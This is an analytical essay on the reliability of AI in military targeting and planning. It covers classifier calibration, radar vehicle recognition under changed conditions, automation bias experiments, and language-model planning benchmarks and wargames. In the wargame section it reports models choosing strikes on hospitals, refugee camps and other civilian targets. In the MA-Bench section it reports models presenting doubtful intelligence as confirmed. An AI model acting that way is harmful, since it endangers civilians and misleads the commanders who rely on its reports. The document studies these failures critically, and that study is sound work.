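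A model is *calibrated* if, among all the pictures it scores at 70 per cent, 70 per cent of its labels are right, and likewise for every other score. To measure how far a model falls short, testers sort labelled test pictures into bins by the score of the winning class. They then compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE):

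ECE = sum over bins of (pictures in bin ÷ all pictures) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here is an invented test with 1,000 pictures.

| Score | Pictures | Average confidence | Correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 60% | 110 (55%) | 5 points | 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 210 (70%) | 10 points | 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 |
| 90–100% | 500 | 95% | 400 (80%) | 15 points | 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 |

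The ECE is 11.5 percentage points, but the bottom row matters far more for a weapon, because the weapon attacks only when the score is high. A commander who asks for 95 per cent certainty would get 80 per cent from this software. That is enough only if a mistaken attack is at most 4 times as bad as a correct attack is good, whereas 95 per cent would be enough for mistakes up to 19 times as bad.

ECE can also be low when the software makes a disastrous error, such as mistaking every ambulance for a troop carrier. Suppose the top bin contains 475 troop carriers and 25 ambulances, and the software labels them all "troop carrier". Accuracy is 95 per cent, which matches the confidence, so the gap is zero. Testers would have to calculate the error separately for each kind of vehicle to notice the problem.

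Developers can often correct the scores with little effort by dividing all the raw numbers by a constant, chosen to give the best match on pictures kept out of training. With two classes, dividing by 2 lowers a score of 95 per cent to 81 without changing which class comes first. More elaborate methods also help. *EviRCOD* (2026), a paper on finding camouflaged objects, reports a new method with an ECE of 2.3 per cent on a benchmark where a rival had 8.3 and was over-confident at almost every level.

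The repair holds for conditions like those in the pictures used to make it. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) compared models that label satellite images and found that existing ones were consistently over-confident in cloudy areas, although its own model's confidence stayed close to the right level. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports that, in a test on small everyday photographs with 15 kinds of damage, such as blur and fog, calibration error rose steadily as the damage got worse, for both right and wrong answers. Some methods recalibrate a model for new conditions, but they need information about those conditions in advance, which *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) describes as a serious limit on their practical use.

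A unit in the field also cannot easily tell when the scores have gone wrong, because nobody there labels the pictures. Without labels, the simplest way to estimate the software's accuracy is to average its confidence scores. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) warns that this average may be higher than the true accuracy once a detector is in use.

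### Three remedies and what each assumes

**Ensembles.** Comparing several versions of a model, as described earlier, works only if the versions disagree when they are wrong. *Von Mises Based Uncertainty Quantification for Closely Spaced Automotive Radar Targets* (2026) relies on independent training to make its copies differ. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) note that ensembles are known to improve calibration. They also tested ensembles whose members keep a range of possible values for each internal setting instead of one value. These did better than ordinary ensembles on unfamiliar data but worse on familiar data, so a designer may have to choose which kind of data to favour.

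There is some military evidence that copies of a network do disagree. For *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, who worked mostly at US Navy and Air Force laboratories, trained 50 copies of a network on simulated radar pictures of ten vehicles, varying only the random starting values. On real radar pictures from similar angles, the copies' accuracy ranged from 70 to 87 per cent. When the radar pointed down at about 30 degrees instead of about 15, it ranged from 10.5 to 95.6 per cent. Two copies that had scored 80 and 81 per cent on the ordinary pictures scored 68 and 45 per cent on the steep ones. The steep set had only 114 pictures of two vehicles, so the exact figures mean little, but copies with such different scores must often have given different answers. An ensemble would probably have registered this disagreement,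 but Rainey and colleagues did not combine the copies into one, and other tests are less encouraging.

**Detecting unfamiliar inputs.** A second program can flag pictures that look unlike the training set. It usually works on the network's *features*, the list of numbers the network computes just before it assigns a label. This method relies on the assumption that anything new enough to cause errors will also change those numbers. Rainey and colleagues tested this assumption too. Their detector measured how far each picture's features were from those of the nearest training picture, and flagged the picture if that distance was greater than 99 per cent of the distances in a reference set.

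It flagged every photograph of a household object and every image of pure noise, but its results on vehicles were much less useful. The table gives the range across the four copies that Rainey and colleagues examined closely.

| Pictures | Flagged as unfamiliar | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without the noise added in training | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, from similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
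| Real, from about 30 degrees | 82–96% | 26–81% |

The detector flagged the simulated pictures more often than the real ones from similar angles, yet the copies labelled the simulated ones more accurately. At the steep angle, the copy with the most flags was also the most accurate. The flags were somewhat useful, since each copy did worse on the flagged real pictures from similar angles than on the unflagged ones. But the least accurate of the four copies made 417 mistakes on the real pictures from similar angles, more than half of them on pictures the detector hadn't flagged. A weapon that held fire on every flag would have held back from many correct attacks and still carried out many wrong ones.

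The method can work well in other settings. *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025) reports that a detector for an autonomous vessel and a small indoor robot separated disturbed from normal operation almost perfectly. A disturbance changes how a ship moves, so it shows up directly in the data. But an ambulance that looks like a troop carrier may barely change the features, which is why the software misidentifies it.

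**Conformal prediction** replaces the single label with a set of labels and controls how often the set leaves out the right one. Developers take a number of labelled pictures that were not used to train the network, for example 99. For each picture, they record a misfit, for example one minus the network's score for the correct label. For a miss rate of at most *ε*, *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) ranks the *N* misfits from smallest to largest and takes number (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up. With 99 pictures and a miss rate of 5 per cent, that is the 95th. If the 95th misfit is 0.75, the software keeps every label that scores at least 25 per cent.

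For the vehicle on the road, the set contains both "troop carrier" and "ambulance". *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes a policy for classifiers in general of acting only when the set has a single label. A weapon that followed this policy would hold fire here. Requiring more certainty makes the sets larger. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) points out that at 100 per cent certainty the set contains every possible label and is useless.

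The guarantee is attractive because it holds even for a badly calibrated network, but it is easy to overestimate. It covers the average over all pictures, so if 1 picture in 20 shows an ambulance, the software can leave "ambulance" out every time and still meet the 95 per cent guarantee. It also covers sets of every size, whereas the weapon acts only on those with one label. If 60 of 100 sets have one label and all five misses fall among them, about 8 per cent of the attacks will be mistaken, rather than 5.

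A more serious problem for a weapon is that the guarantee requires new pictures to be *exchangeable* with the calibration pictures, which roughly means that nobody could tell which were which if the two sets were shuffled together. War breaks this assumption because the calibration pictures come from before the battle, and weather, damage and the enemy's choices all change what comes after. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) mentions variants designed for changed or manipulated data, but these need some limit on how large the change can be, and nobody can set that limit for an opponent. Ensembles and detectors of unfamiliar inputs may also fail in war, depending on the case.

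### Vehicles in new places and from new angles

The clearest recent evidence on changed conditions comes from synthetic aperture radar, which makes pictures of the ground through cloud and darkness. Researchers have long tested recognition software on MSTAR, a public American set of radar pictures of ten military vehicles, and their networks now score about 99 per cent on it. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the vehicle in each picture and trained a network on the thin frame of ground that was left. He then did the same with ATRNet-STAR, a newer and larger set of pictures of 40 types of civilian vehicle.

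| Test | Whole picture | Vehicle blanked out | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, conditions close to training | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes as training | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

In the familiar scenes, the ground alone was enough to identify most vehicles, because each type was imaged in recognisable surroundings. The network for the last row was trained on images of vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, and was 96.8 per cent accurate in those scenes. Its accuracy fell to 22.8 per cent on images from a factory, a town and woodland. Removing the background from these images raised accuracy by 8 percentage points, so the background had been causing errors. A larger model with prior training on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more, and was only 16.8 per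 cent accurate in the new scenes.

This weakens the case for ensembles. Shaya trained each network three times from different random starts, and the three versions scored within about a point of each other in the new scenes. Similar scores don't prove that they made the same mistakes on the same pictures. But all three had learned from the same misleading backgrounds, and retraining on the same pictures does nothing to correct for them.

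Changes in viewing angle reduced accuracy similarly. With 230 pictures of each vehicle for training and checking, average accuracy was 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Networks trained at one angle were 83 to 89 per cent accurate at that angle. Spreading the same number of pictures over more angles didn't help.

Shaya's most worrying result for the munition comes from gaps in the library of known vehicles. He trained a network on pictures of 30 vehicle types at both 15 and 60 degrees, and of ten other types at 15 degrees only. At 60 degrees it identified the 30 types 69 per cent of the time and the other ten only 9 per cent. When the training pictures included no type at 60 degrees, accuracy had been 22 per cent. The network had apparently learned that a steep view meant one of the 30, and it assigned nine-tenths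 of the steep pictures of the other ten types to them. An army with plenty of overhead pictures of enemy troop carriers and none of enemy ambulances would have the same kind of gap. Shaya calls these errors confident misidentifications, but he reports no confidence scores, so his test shows only that the labels were wrong.

The steepest falls come from a single preprint on civilian vehicles, which used fewer training pictures than a well-funded laboratory might collect. A defence ministry could photograph its own vehicles in every setting and from every angle, but it would find that much harder to do with an enemy's.

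Tests with ordinary and infrared cameras point to the same problem but tell us less about identifying targets. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tested detectors built on civilian data against new military pictures, including small and partly hidden objects. It merged tanks, lorries, cars and buses into one class, "vehicle", so even a perfect score would not show that the software could tell a tank from a bus. Shuvo and Panth (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, created thermal, night and obscured versions of an existing set of military drone pictures. Simulated thermal pictures can't show what a real thermal camera would miss. Real infrared pictures from drones vary widely with place, season and sensor, and *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared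 vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) finds large differences between and within datasets.

Researchers chose the scenes and angles in all these tests. The figures, like results from a test range, therefore do not show how high the error rate could be against an enemy who tries to deceive the sensor, as armies in Ukraine now do with decoys.

### The Air Force model and Maven

Two older public accounts suggest that the armed forces encountered these problems in their own systems. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental US Air Force program for recognising missiles. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received pictures of a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. It then received pictures of several missiles from almost directly above, and was right about 25 per cent of the time while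 showing 90 per cent confidence. This calibration gap of about 65 points means that a weapon set to attack at 90 per cent confidence would have been wrong about three times out of four.

Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. He gave round figures in a talk, not a full test report, but his account is easy to believe because changing the viewing angle reduced accuracy similarly in the later radar experiments.

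The other account concerns Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding objects in images and other data. Military Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven was roughly 60 per cent accurate, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a system missed real vehicles or reported vehicles that weren't there, and these mistakes have very different consequences for people nearby. The comparison also leaves out speed, which is mainly what the armed forces wanted from Maven.

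US forces have since used Maven much more. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that 20 people in a US Army corps used Maven to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003, and that American headquarters around the world then adopted such systems. In the 2026 war against Iran, the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to a White House count quoted in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Critics blamed over-reliance on AI for mistaken strikes on civilian buildings. The best-known case, the school in Minab, may have had less to do with recognition. The Decoder, citing American newspaper reports, points to outdated databases and a shortage of money for human review. None of this shows whether Maven recognises objects better than it did in 2024.

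### Passing doubtful cases to a person

The usual safeguard is to let the software handle clear cases and refer the rest to a person. *Uncertainty Aware Human-machine Collaboration in Camouflaged Object Detection* (2025) describes one way to decide which cases to refer. The software compares its results for slightly and heavily altered versions of the same picture and treats a large difference as a sign of uncertainty.

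Referral is attractive when people and machines are good at different things, but it lets the machine decide which cases a person sees. In the invented test of 1,000 pictures, referring everything that scores below 90 per cent would send a person 500 pictures, containing 180 of the software's 280 mistakes. Even someone who never errs couldn't correct the other 100, because those pictures wouldn't be referred. If a new viewing angle cut accuracy in the top bin to 25 per cent, as in the Air Force case, and the scores stayed the same, the number of unchecked mistakes in that bin would rise to 375. The person would still receive 500 pictures, so a change in workload wouldn't alert them to the problem.

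Checking every case would close that gap but slow the process. The reviewer would still see a high score and often have no reason to distrust it. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, an article on a United Nations research report, gives an example. If testing shows that a camera mistakes trees for people, soldiers know to watch for that error. But if an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of radiators for people and testing never revealed the problem, they have no reason to suspect an error until after the shooting. Subtle mistakes are even harder to catch, as Breaking Defense noted about an Air Force trial of planning software.

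Shaya proposes a better rule, which refers cases on grounds other than the software's confidence. The operator of a radar always knows its viewing angle, so the system can compare that angle with the nearest one in the library for each candidate vehicle and send the picture to an analyst when the gap is large. Snow, a new region or a recent software update could trigger referral in the same way. Such rules catch only changes that somebody thought to list, but they still work when the software is wrongly 95 per cent confident. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, a US Air Force official recommends a different precaution, limiting AI to narrow tasks in which operators still have a good idea of what the answer should look like.

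None of this helps the munition above the road, which has lost its link.

### Do people follow wrong advice?

Referral also fails if the person simply accepts what the machine suggests, which is called *automation bias*. The opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied both in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

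In an experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was described as well tested or still in testing, and whether the suggestion was right.

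The main result is that the chance of switching after AI advice varied with how much people knew about AI. The estimated chance was 20 per cent among those with the least background in AI, 25 per cent among those with a little more, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion to AI among complete novices, over-trust among people with a little knowledge, and better balance among the knowledgeable.

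The middle of that curve is more persuasive than its ends. If a switching rate of 20 per cent is a sign of aversion, 16 per cent should be a sign of greater aversion. Switching also isn't an error in itself, since half the suggestions were right. In the practice rounds, the average participant got 53 per cent of the answers right, barely better than chance. Somebody who is guessing has good reason to take advice, especially from an adviser described as well tested. Horowitz and Kahn do have some evidence on accuracy, since among people who had done badly in practice, those who knew more about AI made better use of its advice.

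In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They describe the result as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or under and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the advice against the picture.

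Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all these rounds, including those where the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. For rounds where the advice was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, that cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent. This large difference counts against the assumption that soldiers will accept whatever a screen shows them. The cadets also paid more attention to whether the adviser had been well tested.

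Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training explains the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove this. The cadets had much better practice scores, 77 per cent against 52, and took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar. Adjusting for these factors helps, but the study still compares two separate groups and isn't a controlled trial of training. In practice, sergeants and junior officers would watch the screens, not cadets.

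The two groups showed similar levels of under-trust. By the published count, cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent. These figures probably exaggerate under-trust, because the count seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to reject. With five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44 per cent of them, 236 cadets would have had about 520 rounds with advice, close to the published total of 516. Kahn and colleagues also caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the machine.

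The advice in both experiments was wrong about as often as it was right. A fielded system would be right much more often, at least in familiar conditions. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation errors with an aid that is constantly accurate. A crew that has seen the software succeed 500 times may therefore check its next answer less carefully than a cadet seeing it for the first time. Nobody in either experiment was tired, under fire or responsible for a death, so the results can't show whether fear would make people rely on the machine or ignore it.

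Both experiments also measured only what people did after receiving a suggestion, not whether they would notice a mistake that the software never brought to their attention. Such a mistake occurs under referral when the software gives an ambulance a 95 per cent score as a troop carrier, because the picture doesn't reach the person who was supposed to check it.

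## Simulations: AI planners and language models in wargames

Somebody used a plan to set the area, time limit and target list for the munition above the road. Armed forces are now trying out software that writes such plans. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists several American projects of this kind, including Thunderforge, for which the Pentagon hired Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft in March 2025. Thunderforge is meant to draft operational plans and orders for headquarters in Europe and the Pacific and test them in simulated battles. A mistake in a plan can do more harm than one misread picture because it affects every weapon launched under that plan.

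### How doctrine reaches a language model

Most of the newer planning systems use language models, which write by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next. The simplest way to give such a model doctrine is to paste it into the prompt, the text the model receives with each request. The prompt for COA-GPT, a prototype that Goecks and Waytowich described in 2024, included excerpts of doctrine and a request for a *course of action*, a candidate plan that a staff prepares for its commander. Somebody has to choose the excerpts, and long prompts are slow and expensive to process.

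Document retrieval automates that choice. Software splits the manuals into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the request, finds the passages with the closest numbers and adds them to the prompt. An army can then replace an outdated manual without retraining the model. But the search can miss relevant passages. For example, a request about crossing a river may retrieve the chapter on bridging but not the paragraph in another manual about sparing dams.

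Further training on manuals adjusts a model's internal settings so that its output becomes more like them. The model then doesn't need to search the manuals, but nobody can trace a given sentence to a particular page, and it is hard to remove a rule that the army has withdrawn. General-purpose models have already had some of this training, since many American manuals are on the internet.

### How software generates and scores a plan

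*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) sets out the usual steps in a design for the kind of planning the South Korean armed forces do. A language model extracts the tasks from headquarters' order. Other software maps the terrain and the enemy and generates several plans. The system then simulates each plan against the enemy's most likely plan and compares the results by chance of success, expected losses and reliability.

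Scouts rarely find every enemy unit, so their design also uses a generative model to fill in the others from enemy doctrine, for example by placing artillery on the far slopes of high ground. The map shows observed units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines. A human reader can see which positions are estimates, but a simulation has to give each unit a specific position. If the enemy doesn't follow its own doctrine, a plan can score well in the simulation because the model put enemy units in the wrong places.

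Park and colleagues propose an architecture but do not measure its performance. They state that current AI can generate "all possible CoA options", which is hard to believe because even the five-step problem described earlier has more than 600 trillion possible plans.

Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, do report results, from 50 invented scenarios. Their software gives each plan a quality score:

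quality = 0.5 × effectiveness − 0.3 × cost − 0.2 × risk

The friendly side won 92 per cent of the simulated battles when the enemy used a single randomly generated reply, and 82 per cent when the enemy generated eight replies and used the one with the highest quality. A plan's high win rate against a single reply may therefore be partly due to weak opposition. The friendly side also won 82 per cent when five specialised planning programs proposed plans and revised them after criticism.

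An enemy that also considered how well its replies matched doctrine reduced the friendly side's wins to 80 per cent. This is weak evidence for following doctrine, because the difference is one battle in 50 and the formula for the battles multiplies each side's strength by a doctrine score, which makes a conforming plan stronger by definition. The programs chose their plans by random sampling and did not use a language model. Vidra and colleagues also found that one scenario setting had never affected the plans, so a test of sensitivity to it had shown a change of exactly zero. That result could have been mistaken for evidence of robustness.

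### MA-Bench

Scale AI, one of the Thunderforge companies, has run a much larger test on actual language models. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty of them on *mission analysis*, the stage at which a staff defines its problem before anyone proposes a plan. Each of ten invented crises comes with ten to twelve documents, such as intelligence summaries, lists of forces, legal annexes and the commander's guidance. In one crisis, the United States is protecting Cuban civilians and has orders to prepare, but not begin, an operation for regime change. The documents have gaps, unconfirmed reports and conflicting figures. The model must turn them into a brief of at most 3,000 words on twelve subjects, including tasks, assumptions, risks and the information the commander still needs.

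Planning experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail items for grading the briefs. Most are requirements, worth 9, 5 or 2 points depending on importance. The rest are mistakes, which subtract 5 or 9 points. The score is the points earned minus the points lost, divided by the points available. For example, a brief that meets all its requirements, worth 9, 5 and 2 points, but makes one 9-point mistake scores (16 − 9)/16, or 0.44.

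| Model | Score | Items right | Listed mistakes per brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.574 | 62% | 3.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.540 | 58% | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.514 | 56% | 4.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.505 | 56% | 3.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.485 | 53% | 3.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.340 | 41% | 5.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B (lowest of the twenty) | 0.302 | 38% | 4.5 |

With only ten crises, each score is uncertain by about 0.08 either way, so the order of models with adjacent scores means little. Letting the models reason for longer changed their scores by no more than 0.08, and sometimes lowered them. Removing the word limit had a larger effect, raising the average score by about 0.1 and moving Claude Opus 5 into first place with 0.699. The models had therefore missed some points only because a brief of normal length left no room for them.

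The models met 58 per cent of the requirements when one document stated the answer, 49 per cent when they had to combine several facts, and 33 per cent when they had to infer a judgement that no document contained. They did best at listing what the force must and must not do (72 per cent) and worst at working out what the commander would need to know for coming decisions (31 per cent).

At least 60 per cent of the failures were plain omissions, and fewer than 2 per cent were false or unsupported statements. One brief by Claude Opus 5 three times cited the paragraph that names the partner governments, but referred to them only as "willing regional partners". It also listed the Cuban regime's weaknesses in one place and proposed publishing evidence of killings in another, without explaining how protecting civilians would weaken the regime.

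A more important failure for battlefield uncertainty is that the models often left out doubts stated in their source documents. In one crisis, the intelligence summary attributes an attack to an Iranian proxy with moderate confidence, and a brief that presents this as confirmed loses nine points. In the sections on known facts, where unconfirmed reports can easily slip in, the models made the listed mistakes in 44 per cent of the cases where they could have. Clausewitz worried about officers who couldn't tell that a report was doubtful, but here the documents marked the doubt.

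The provider's content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's 50 briefs in mid-sentence. These were all five briefs for one crisis and four of the five for another. A staff that relied on this model could have lost its planner at the start of a war without being told why.

GPT-5.6, another language model, graded every brief without seeing the original documents. To check its grades, four qualified planners graded a sample of 190 items. The planners split evenly on 26 items. On the other 164, GPT-5.6's grades matched the majority's 78 per cent of the time, about as often as the planners agreed with one another. A second grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ranked the models in nearly the same order. Agreement was only 64 per cent on the most serious mistakes, where confusing wording caused problems, so the omission figures are more reliable than the mistake counts.

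The study's largest gap is that it has no human comparison. A planning team needs a week or more to write such a brief, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used their experts' time on the grading items instead. The results therefore don't show whether a good staff would also miss a third of these points or almost none.

### The claim of 91 per cent

*Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali, 2026) reports a far higher figure, a doctrinal consistency of 91 per cent, for a model trained on 336 military publications, among other texts.

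Their paper uses the figure of 91 per cent in two ways. In one passage, it is the share of the contradictions the model reports between manuals that are real. In another, it is how consistent the model's own plans are with doctrine, up from 84 per cent before a last stage of training. Software could easily be good at finding contradictions but poor at writing plans that follow doctrine.

Imanov and colleagues made the measurement themselves, with a panel of 47 unnamed senior officers. Forty-seven senior officers also annotated the plans used to train the model. They were apparently the same people, in which case the model may have learned the panel's preferences. Training also penalised output that differed from key doctrinal principles, which pushed the model towards the result that scores well on the test.

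Nobody outside the team can repeat the test, because Imanov and colleagues have withheld the model and its classified training data. There are also reasons to doubt their published figures. They give the size of the training data as 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in some places and 2.048 trillion in others. Both could be true only if the model went through the same text about a thousand times. They report 73 per cent accuracy in predicting events a year ahead, but the test covered decisions made between 1945 and 2020, and the training data included histories of wars from that period, so the model may already have seen the outcomes. They also claim that the system already runs on secret American networks, which would be very unusual for the work of three researchers at universities in Denmark and Turkey.

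The 91 per cent figure is best treated as unconfirmed until someone independent can test the model. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, by contrast, have released their documents, prompts, briefs and individual verdicts, so anyone can check the 62 per cent figure.

### Machine and human staffs in the DASH experiments

The US Air Force has directly compared machine planners with human ones in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes the first, a two-week event in Las Vegas in April 2025. Programmers built planning tools, and officers tried them in simulated battles. Staff made decisions seven times as fast with the tools, according to the Air Force's account in *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle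 staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* (Breaking Defense).

Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that the second experiment took place in August. Machines produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams. They were about as accurate as people, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Two companies' programs each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

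Having that many solutions gives officers more choice but also more to check. The Air Force mentions one case in which 70 per cent of recommendations were valid and a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 90 of 300 solutions would be invalid. An officer who spent a minute checking each of the 300 would need five hours to find the invalid ones, so much of the benefit of generating them in seconds would be lost.

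Major General Robert Claude made a similar point that September. He told reporters that a human would have to stay in the loop "for the foreseeable future" to make sure that all the plans were viable, according to Breaking Defense. The algorithms had worked about 400 times as fast as a human staff, but some of their plans would have failed.

According to the U.S. Air Force's *Human machine teaming in battle management*, people in the third experiment took about 19 minutes to develop courses of action, and only 48 per cent of their options were viable. The machines took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best machine's options were viable.

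This compares the best machine with the typical human result, and the Air Force, which runs the programme, describes the results as initial. The plans also had to fit limits on fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces, which a computer can check exactly. A plan can meet all of these limits and still send aircraft to a place the enemy has already left. Even so, the result casts doubt on whether human plans are sound, and if more than half of a hurried staff's options won't work, an imperfect machine could improve on them.

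### What models choose to attack

Most early research on how language models behave in crises dates from 2024. Rivera and colleagues had models play countries and scored how far they escalated. Lamparth and colleagues found that models and human experts behaved differently in wargames. Both studies used models that are now long out of date.

Drinkall adapted Rivera's software to study targeting. Each simulation had six fictional countries, all played by the same model, in a crisis lasting 14 turns. On every turn, each country could choose up to three of 30 actions, which ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. Five of the possible strikes were on military targets, five on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on *dual-use* targets, such as ports and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models.

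| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

A simulation could contain 252 actions, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target only about 1.4 per cent of the time. But the menu labelled these targets plainly, so a hospital could not be mistaken for a barracks. The strikes also became more harmful as the crisis went on. Drinkall gave each dual-use or civilian target a rough casualty figure based on past attacks, and the average for the chosen targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, an increase that a test of one or two turns would have missed.

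Drinkall acknowledges that the simulation left out uncertain information, despite the "fog of war" in the paper's title. It therefore tested whether a model would knowingly attack civilians, not whether it could recognise them. Half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and no human players faced the same choices. The evidence that models differ is stronger, at least for LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5. An army's choice of supplier therefore affects how often its planning software will propose unlawful strikes, even if no one has measured the rate.

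These three models are now old too. Park and colleagues describe later simulations with newer versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, some of which played opposing national leaders. They conclude that such models can reason about strategy and weigh the risk of escalation. This skill is not evidence of restraint, however, because a model that reasons well about escalation may still escalate.

### Quoting, following and departing from doctrine

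Suppose a manual tells commanders to keep a reserve. A model can quote this rule correctly and follow it by writing a plan that holds back 30 of 100 drones. But identical drones may all fail together, so a good planner would depart from the usual practice and hold back something else. Mission command depends on subordinates who can make this kind of judgment.

Tests often mix these abilities. Imanov and colleagues tested something close to quoting with 5,000 questions on military facts. They report that 3.2 per cent of the answers were invented, but nobody can check this result either. MA-Bench measures how well a model follows doctrine, since its items describe what American joint doctrine expects of a mission analysis. The DASH figures measure whether a plan could work, not whether it follows a manual.

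None of these tests measures whether a model departs from doctrine when it should. The closest are the MA-Bench requirements that call for inference, and the models met only a third of them. In the Cuban crisis, for example, a good brief describes the tension between protecting civilians now and preparing for regime change. A planner has to notice such conflicts before deciding that the standard approach doesn't fit.

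A model can score highly for following doctrine even if it is unable to depart from it. If 95 of 100 scenarios suit the manual, a model that always follows it is right 95 times. A model that recognises all five exceptions but wrongly abandons the manual in five ordinary cases gets the same score. To distinguish the two, testers would need pairs of scenarios that differ only in the detail that makes the manual wrong, and would have to count both missed and needless departures.

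They would also need graders who agree on when doctrine is wrong. The four planners in the MA-Bench study couldn't reach a majority on 26 of 190 simpler questions, and a grader using a checklist based on doctrine may mark a brilliant departure from it as an error. Judging a plan by its outcome avoids that problem. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues note that Goecks and Waytowich did this with COA-GPT by scoring its plans in simulated engagements. But every simulation contains assumptions about what wins battles, and in the work of Vidra and colleagues, doctrine was one of them.

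The models tested in MA-Bench were probably trained on the published American manuals. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues accept this, because the manuals don't show what a particular set of documents implies. But the scores may not predict performance on doctrine outside the training data, including any new doctrine for autonomous weapons. Now that the MA-Bench documents and grading items are public, later models may also be trained on the answers.

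### From a planning aid to a weapon

The uncertainty in these tests is scripted. In MA-Bench, the documents label doubtful reports and don't change while the model writes. In the adversarial simulations, the enemy picks from at most 16 generated replies. A real enemy plants false reports without labels, watches how the planning software responds, and tries again.

A planning model also works under much easier conditions than a weapon. It has documents to read and usually a person to check its answer. Imanov and colleagues state that their larger model needs 142 gigabytes of graphics memory and takes 174 seconds to write a long answer, almost half of the six minutes the munition has left. Smaller and faster programs exist, but none of these experiments asked one to decide whether to fire at a vehicle that might be an ambulance. A good planning score is therefore no evidence that a model could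 control the munition.

Planning software could affect the munition sooner through the limits that people load before launch. Suppose an intelligence summary mentions that a field hospital has started using the road, and the model leaves this out of its brief. The omission adds no false statement to the brief, so the officer who sets the search area would have to read the original documents to find it, which is the work the software was supposed to save.

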